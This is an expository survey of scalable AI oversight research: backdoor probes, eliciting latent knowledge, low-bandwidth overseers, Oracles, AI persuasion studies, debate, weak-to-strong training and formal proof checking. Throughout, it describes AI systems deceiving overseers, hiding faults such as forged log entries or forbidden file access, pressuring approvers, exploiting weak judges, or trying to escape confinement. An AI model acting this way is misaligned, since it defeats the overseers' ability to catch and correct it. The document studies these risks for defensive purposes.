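Wen and colleagues tried a probe on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when its input contained a certain trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program, the probe identified the flawed one about 99 percent of the time. On Wen and colleagues' own model after RLHF, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that this model had no internal representation of its programs as wrong, so the probe had nothing to detect.

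*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a simpler test that doesn't require looking inside the model. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning partway through and make it answer immediately. They also ask a monitor to predict the model's final answer from the same partial reasoning. If the model consistently gives its final answer at that point but the monitor can't predict it, the model has probably settled on the answer without stating it in its reasoning.

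### Getting a model to report what it knows

In the installation example, the assistant has information about whether CUDA failed, so the user could ask it. But it is hard to train the assistant to answer truthfully when she can't check the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge*. When the assistant has information the user lacks, its requests for approval can also be uninformative, as in the off-switch game with hidden information.

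Training the system on questions whose answers the overseer knows, and rewarding correct answers, is a natural approach, but at least two strategies would earn full reward. The system could report what it knows, or it could report what it predicts the overseer would believe from the evidence available to her. If the closing balance shows that a payment was too large, both strategies give the same answer. They differ when the invoice agent has opened a forbidden file and the overseer's records don't list file access. The system would report the file under the first strategy and say that nothing happened under the second.

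The overseer can't tell which strategy the system has learned by asking more questions of the same kind. Training may even favour the wrong strategy. If she grades answers about files by her own mistaken belief, she will penalize correct answers. A critique that points to evidence she can check avoids this problem, but some faults leave no such evidence.

In work published in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find what a model knows without using human labels. They looked for a pattern in its internal activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, since one must be true and the other false. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed later that year that other patterns also meet this condition, including one that tracked the opinion of a character in the text.

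In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved. They add that a model may represent the world in concepts that don't match human ones, so even an honest report would need translating. They also point to research on combining many easily collected judgements based on partial information with a few that are harder to collect and based on a full view.

For the invoice agent, the expensive check might be an auditor examining the computer's own record of file access. If 2 percent of runs are faulty and one fault in five involves a forbidden file, the auditor would need to examine about 750 random runs for a 95 percent chance of finding one such fault. The firm could test the agent's honesty much sooner by asking the agent about file access in a few runs where the firm already knows, from records the overseer never sees, that the agent opened a forbidden file.

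## Can a channel carry too much to be safe?

An overseer who can't see a fault needs more information, but any channel that lets a system explain its work also lets it mislead her. If the invoice agent can write a paragraph about an odd payment, it can also make a fraudulent payment look routine, or warn that the supplier will sue unless she approves within the hour. It could do neither if she saw only the closing balance. Some researchers have therefore proposed restricting the information overseers receive.

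### Two kinds of overseer

The proposal comes from Paul Christiano's work on *iterated distillation and amplification*. In this training method, an overseer answers a hard question by splitting it among many copies of an AI assistant. A new model learns to give the same answers directly, and the overseer then repeats the process with copies of the new model. To see what the method could achieve, Christiano imagines splitting the question among many copies of the overseer instead.

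William Saunders, who led the experiments on blocking in Atari games and on critiques of summaries, noticed that people discussing the method pictured this overseer in two different ways. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the material as she can and accepts any request in ordinary language. A *low-bandwidth overseer* can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set, including both the original question and the answers from other copies. She can still pass material to another copy without looking at it.

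Limiting how much an overseer reads at once is meant to protect her from attacks. Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Combining several copies of an overseer corrects random lapses, but if ten copies read the same convincing argument, all ten will be persuaded. A larger group is also more likely to meet an attack. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of meeting one, the chance that at least one copy in a million does is 63 percent, and that copy can pass the attack on to the others.

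Christiano's defence is to split questions until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. For example, "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" leads to the simpler question "When did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for something the copy need not read in full. Many other questions lead to the same simpler one, so you can infer little about the original question from it. Christiano calculates that if each question splits into 16 pieces, each piece must lose about 5 bits of information about the original to count as simpler. The defence works if the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs.

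### How much is safe to read?

Saunders reports Christiano's guess that an overseer open to 10⁸ possible inputs is probably safe, and one open to 10³⁰ is probably unsafe. In bits, the two figures are log₂ 10⁸, or about 27, and log₂ 10³⁰, or about 100. Saunders gives examples of what would fit:

| Kind of input | About 27 bits | About 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
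| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

The figures for typical English may be too high. At one bit per character, the estimate used earlier for typing, the limits would be about 5 and 20 words. A 60-character line of the invoice agent's log would carry 60 bits, more than twice the amount Christiano considers probably safe.

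Christiano's essay counts something slightly different. It imagines drawing questions at random by some well-meaning method and asks how many draws it would take to hit an attack. The complexity of a question Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability of drawing it. A question that comes up once in a million draws has about 20 bits of complexity, however long it is. By this measure, a long but ordinary question can be safer than a short, strange one.

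People could test the lower figure. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random draws would, so a year of the team's work would be equivalent to testing 20 million to 2 billion random questions. But even at the higher rate, testing the equivalent of 10³⁰ random questions would take the team more than 10²⁰ years. Both figures are intuitions, and Christiano says he isn't sure where between them attacks would start to appear.

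### The overseer as a lookup table

If an overseer can receive only a finite set of inputs, someone could show her every one in advance, record her responses and then use the resulting lookup table in her place. For 10⁸ inputs at 30 seconds each, this would take about 420 people one year. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should equally doubt that many low-bandwidth overseers could.

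The argument holds only if the overseer forgets each input before she sees the next. If she remembered them, a hundred inputs of 27 bits would amount to one input of 2,700 bits, and an attack could be spread across several inputs.

An advantage of a table is that people could inspect its entries before relying on them. Christiano hopes for a small "core" of questions that could produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning when used often enough. He gives about even odds that, if the method works well, it will rest on a core people understand rather than a messy one learned from human behaviour.

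### What is lost when tasks are cut up

Wei Dai, who took part in the early discussions of the proposal, pointed out that people can't break some of what they know into parts. A translator may have learned French from thousands of examples without being able to state the rules she follows. She can use that knowledge only by reading a whole phrase. If several overseers each see only two words of a sentence, none of them can use such knowledge.

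Christiano accepts that after enough splitting, the group may not know French at all and can only recommend consulting a dictionary. He replies that the group doesn't need to contain such knowledge if it can learn to use outside sources safely, including human translators. He acknowledges that this separates the security problem from the rest of training without solving it. A translator's text is also an input and might contain an attack.

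Scientific work may be harder still to divide. Critics argue that a researcher must hold a great deal in mind at once. If it takes a week to absorb what others have found, and each helper works for only a week, nobody moves the work forward. Defenders answer that different helpers could hold different parts of a theory, and that people can divide anything they can state formally. They agree that nobody knows whether this works for the hardest problems. One participant liked explicit reasoning because it is easier to predict than intuition, but later expected that the pieces would be tiny and that people would hardly understand how they fit together.

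The resulting systems may also be weaker than systems trained in the usual way, which would give developers a reason not to build them. Some researchers who favour amplification in general doubt that the low-bandwidth version would be competitive. Its defenders reply that nobody would run the huge group of copies. The group only defines the behaviour that training aims for, and a trained model stands in for most of the copies at each stage. This answers the worry about speed, but if the group performs poorly, a model that imitates it would too.

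Splitting a task can also create a danger that none of the pieces has on its own. Suppose a copy asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions sound harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues its own rough model of the user's values, even where the model is wrong and she would object. Christiano expects overseers to avoid such mistakes only if researchers first develop a better theory of what causes them.

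In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the whole approach. He sees no concrete version in which all the parts work at once, because the answers to some of his objections seem to make other difficulties worse. Saunders is more hopeful and suggests that high-bandwidth overseers might still serve as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited time.

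### Systems that may give only short answers

Another approach restricts the system's output. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, analyse *Oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the Oracle aims to escape its confinement and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. A *low-bandwidth Oracle* must choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. The list could be just "yes" and "no", or every message shorter than the shortest one that could do harm.

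The Oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several safe ones. Two Oracles could do the same. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half and settle the first Oracle's reward before asking the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

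A short answer can do harm without persuading anyone of anything complicated. If an Oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy it and make the prediction true. If the overseer asks the invoice agent whether an account belongs to the supplier, a false "yes" carries only one bit but is enough to lose the money.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an Oracle whose answers can be any length. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the answer, and software later rewards the Oracle by scoring the answer against what happened. On all other occasions, people read the answer but the Oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by influencing them. The method suits questions that software can score, such as a forecast of next month's cash balance, but not questions that require human judgement, such as whether a payment policy is sensible.

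### How persuasive AI-written argument is

Recent experiments have measured some of the danger that these proposals assume. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a conversation with a one-line hint that only named one of two answers. In one experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received AI advice on five of them. On the last of the five, the AI always argued against a correct answer, which students had given with an average confidence of 95 percent. After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42 percent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 percent after the hint.

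An assistant's record of mistakes protected people only if they learned the right answer after each question. When they did, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent of people in conversation, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the figures were 48 percent for the assistant that had always been wrong and 38 percent for the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. An overseer who can't check a system's work is in the same position as the people without feedback.

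*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes AI arguments persuasive in much larger experiments, in which 76,977 people in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of opinion change. Many of the claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

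*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, restricted the AI's output directly. It compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds.

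The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters and limited some of the AI models to roughly human length and speed. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The restriction eliminated that advantage and reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. It changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Across conversations, though, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

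People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Most of the persuasion wore off with time, and among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this offers little protection to an overseer who approves a payment right after reading the argument for it.

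*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to oversight than forming political opinions. In it, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not make people more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and reliance on wrong predictions seemed to rise at least as much as reliance on right ones. The extreme style seemed less effective than the milder ones, so an explanation doesn't have to be written to persuade to make people trust a wrong answer.

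### Less to read, more to send back

A narrower observation side would probably have protected some of the people in these experiments, but it can also remove what helps people recognize the truth. In the earlier rounds of the experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded people who received no feedback to accept true answers 81 percent of the time and false ones 48 percent of the time. With one-line hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent, so true answers no longer had an advantage. This analysis was exploratory, and the true and false advice came from different assistants, so each assistant's record might explain part of the difference.

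The invoice agent's full log carries about 30,000 bits at one bit per character. Naming a fault takes only 6.6 bits, well within a 27-bit limit, but someone has to find the fault first and report it honestly. If the agent writes the report, it may leave out the forged log entry. A large group of low-bandwidth overseers could check account numbers against the supplier list a few digits at a time. They would be more likely to miss a series of payments that each look normal but together drain the account, unless someone had thought to ask for the total.

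It may be better to restrict the kind of information than the amount. In the fact-checking study by Google researchers, people did better when they saw the AI's search results and quotations without its verdict or explanation. The firm could show its overseer the bank's payment records and leave out the agent's arguments. She would still need some protection against selective evidence, which is easier to provide if the records come from the bank and not from the agent.

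The overseer's feedback doesn't carry the same risk. If she writes a full correction instead of clicking "no", the agent learns more about what she wants, but she doesn't read anything new that could mislead her. The correction mainly takes more of her time. An agent might use detailed comments to learn what convinces her, but the models that learned to manipulate simulated users needed only ratings. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to a person's views or background increased the change in opinion by only 0.43 percentage points. Even a firm that keeps the agent's explanations from its overseer can let her write comments of any length.

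## Which channels still work when the system is more capable than its overseer?

People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't cook may still know that the soup is too salty. People could supervise AI systems far more capable than they are if judging stays easier than doing as the systems improve, but researchers disagree about whether it will.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields. For example, comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the same idea from the theory of computing: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the completed grid in a minute or two.

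The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in the same year that this is not true in general. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Wentworth has also used the example of single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow air out of the room and so draw warm air in from outside. Many buyers notice only the cold air in front of the machine.

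The air conditioner is harder to judge than a sudoku solution because its fault is somewhere buyers don't look, whereas everything that matters in a sudoku is on the page. Training on people's approval can favour hidden faults like this one, so how reliable a feedback signal remains depends on what it requires of the overseer.

### What each signal requires

| The overseer must be able to | Signals that depend on this | What limits them as the gap grows |
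|---|---|---|
| Do the task | Demonstration | The system already does it better than she can |
| Improve the result | Edit, physical guidance | Her changes may make the work worse |
| Rank two results | Comparison | The better result may not look better to her |
| Recognize an acceptable result | Approval, rating | Work with a hidden fault looks acceptable |
| Locate a fault | Critique, well-timed stop | She can point out only faults she understands |
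| Check one small step | Verdict on a single claim | Someone else has to find the right step |

Suppose the invoice agent becomes so good at timing payments to earn discounts that nobody at the firm can match it. A demonstration by the overseer would teach it worse timing, and she would be guessing if she chose between two of its payment plans. But she could still check whether a payment went to an account on the supplier list.

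Checking a small step requires the least ability, but the agent makes thousands of payments, and the overseer needs to know which one to check. Another AI's critique can point to one, but the critique may be wrong. Debate lets the agent respond to it.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue in front of a human judge:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each states an answer.
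2. They take turns making short statements, including objections to each other's claims.
3. The judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and both train on the result.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so she doesn't have to compare every feature of the two places.

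The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, the best way to win is to be honest. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the claim holds when facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters more persuasive than themselves.

Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose the invoice agent reports that 300 of 1,024 invoices contained a supplier's mistake. The overseer needs ten minutes to check one invoice, so checking them all would take about 171 hours. A second AI, the critic, says the count is wrong. The agent must then give a separate count for each half of the invoices, and the critic names the half whose count is wrong. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the overseer checks. Irving and colleagues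 describe the same procedure using a count of prime numbers.

"AI Safety via Debate" also compares debate to the way computer scientists classify problems by difficulty. A judge working alone can handle only problems she can solve quickly (the class P). If an AI supplies an answer with evidence, she can also handle problems that are hard to solve but quick to check, such as large sudokus (NP). Each round of objections and replies extends the range further, and with enough rounds it includes every problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took (PSPACE). In Go, for example, a novice can't judge a champion's move, but she can count the score after two champions have played the game to the end.

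The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge reliably settles the last step. Irving and colleagues describe the comparison as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all such problems.

### A judge who sees only a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from four or six random pixels. Two AI debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The table shows how often the true digit won.

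| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest debater won only if it beat all nine possible lies about an image. Debate therefore made much better use of the very little that the judge could observe. Making the liar commit to one claim helped considerably, because a liar who can adapt to each new pixel is harder to catch.

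The remaining lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't show that a spot was blank, which might have proved that the digit was not an 8. Missing ink was therefore hard to notice, much as a missing check was for the invoice overseer.

Neither debater could lie about a pixel, and debate depends on evidence that can't be faked. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. If the firm has no trustworthy record of which files the invoice agent opened, a debate about it would give the judge only the two agents' competing claims.

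### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The critic also has to be able to find the fault. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges in which dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't tell which. If it has to pick one to attack, it will probably pick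 a true one and lose.

One solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a program, they would have to write documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance. Debate then loses much of its advantage, because someone has to write the whole argument instead of following one line of it.

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the argument short by letting the honest side be uncertain:

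1. The *prover* divides its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* says how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check.

The prover's reward for pointing out an error in the estimator's probabilities grows with the size of the error. In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that one of the ten statements is false and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. It can therefore reject the claim that the number is prime without finding a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either. If it picks a range at random, the estimate is usually off by only 10 percentage points. After another round of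 the same method, it is usually off by about 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator needs only moderately more computation than a dishonest prover to avoid losing to it on average. The guarantee for an honest prover also requires *stability*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ.

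Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten parts and fails when any one of them fails, ρ is 10. The protocol guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which it divides the argument. With three levels, this reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

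The protocol may reject a correct argument that depends on every detail, because it can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one. The estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can make only a few claims per round. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

### Human judges

The best-known experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI models debated questions about a story that only they could read. People picked the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. These results show that debaters can bring out evidence hidden from the judge, but they may not apply to a judge who can't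 understand the evidence.

Later that year, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind used AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. They added tasks such as mathematics, programming and logic, in which the judge could see the whole problem. Debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. But when the judge could see the whole problem, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people in an earlier consultancy experiment made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

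Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on subjects they knew little about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the general subject. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements.

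Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and guessing would have been right half the time. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a verdict that is right 57.6 percent of the time gives less than 0.02 bits of information about which one is correct.

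Pooling people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Confident people were also more likely to be right. Among everyone who judged the statement their debate was about, 61 percent of answers were correct, compared with 74 percent among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A firm could use confidence ratings to decide which verdicts need a second check, although this would leave many cases unsettled.

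Debaters can also exploit predictable errors in human reasoning. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater sometimes used an argument designed to do this. Judges of these debates sided with that debater in 121 of 196 written explanations (62 percent). Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, but the groups were small and some cases were harder than others.

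### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Researchers can use weaker AI models in place of human overseers, which lets them run thousands of debates and measure the capability gap directly. The results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be due to chance.

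Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. A strong model, the proposer, offered a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and another copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher when it heard from both the proposer and the critic than when it heard only from the proposer. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

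Debate helped one pair of models despite a large gap in capability. The critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent, yet the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. One of the programming pairs that did not benefit had a much smaller gap, with scores of 65 and 52 percent. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. They treat this rule as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

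Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the benefit, since further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests that the overseer of the invoice agent may not need a long debate if she has one objection that she can test.

### Training with a weaker judge

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do worse once a model trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using as the judge a weaker model that could solve 66.7 percent of the problems itself. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

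With the judge alone, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and the judge alone. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

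Making the judge even weaker sped up the decline, but an extra round of debate offset this. The critic also needed a limit of 150 words or fewer. Without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation by default, and acknowledge that a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a real fault clearly.

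### How oversight declines as the gap grows

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games: a debate, the hidden-role game Mafia, a search for a backdoor hidden in code, and a war game in which an overseer decides whether to follow an adviser. They rated each model's ability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games for every loss. When the stronger model had a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in the backdoor game and 9.4 percent in the war game.

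These estimates already account for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Success declined further as the capability gap between overseer and system grew. Oversight succeeded most often in debate, but the games differ so much that the figures don't predict how often a person would catch an accounting mistake.

The decline might also have a mathematical cause. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies simplified agents with different amounts of memory. In one example, one agent can distinguish 781 kinds of situation and another, with less memory, can distinguish 289. If the situations are equally common, the agent with more memory must send at least log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 ≈ 1.4 bits per step for the other to follow its intentions fully. A larger gap in memory can raise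 this minimum.

If a similar minimum applied to RLHF, the number of comparisons needed would grow with the capability gap, because each comparison carries at most one bit. This is a conjecture, because the theorem concerns a more capable agent informing a less capable one, whereas in RLHF the less capable overseer informs the more capable system. Nixon also describes applications that don't follow directly from a theorem as qualitative.

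### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-strong training* accepts that the overseer will make mistakes and relies on the stronger system not to copy them all. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by

gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

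Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 90 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75 percent when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Encouraging it to trust its own confident answers when they differed from the labels raised this to nearly 80 percent. It did much worse at learning to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task of a reward model in RLHF.

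A strong model can outperform its teacher because the labels, as in RLHF, mainly select among things the model can already do. Random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out, but the model may learn a mistake that the teacher makes every time.

Elasky and colleagues describe the approach as viable in principle. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the trained model overtook its judge even without a critic, but then learned to exploit the judge's errors. Burns and colleagues trained on a fixed set of labels, so their model could not search for answers that would fool the teacher.

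### When one bit is enough

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument, so the overseer can be far less capable than the system. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a *formal proof* as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the *kernel* checks them.

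On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It has 17 million lines, so someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

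The checker's verdict is one bit, like a human's approval, but it is far more reliable. Suppose only one in 1,000 proposed proofs of a famous conjecture is correct, and an expert accepts every correct proof but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, she would accept the correct one and about 50 wrong ones, so only about one in 51 of the proofs she accepts would be correct. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof would accept only the correct one. Persuasive writing also doesn't affect the checker, because it tests only whether each step follows the rules.

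An AI can therefore make any number of attempts without using up anyone's time. Formal proofs used to take a lot of human work. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026, Anthropic's models took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What people still have to check

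A person has to check that the computer has proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3). But Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. The more dangerous error is a statement that is true and provable but weaker than people think.

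Some statements are hard to read. The classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math proved in Lean in October 2026, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The author also found that of the 290 papers OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said the code did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked" could easily assume so.

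The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already put its statement into Mathlib, Lean's main library, and examined it carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four things:

- The statement in Mathlib correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
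- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

The last check guards against errors in the checking software. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI try this without being told to, but in response he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The communities used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

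Having a valid proof also doesn't mean people understand why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft, explains the argument in ordinary mathematical language but still depends on 13 statements it doesn't fully prove. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. Lean's verification may be enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether a result is correct.

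### Why most tasks have no such checker

Most work has no definition of success precise enough for a computer to test. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that open-ended work often lacks verifiable answers even for single steps.

Parts of the invoice agent's job do have clear rules, and a program could enforce them however capable the agent became. But each rule relies on a fact or a decision from outside the program:

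| Fault | What a program could check | What a person still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | The payment matches the invoice | Whether the invoice is correct |
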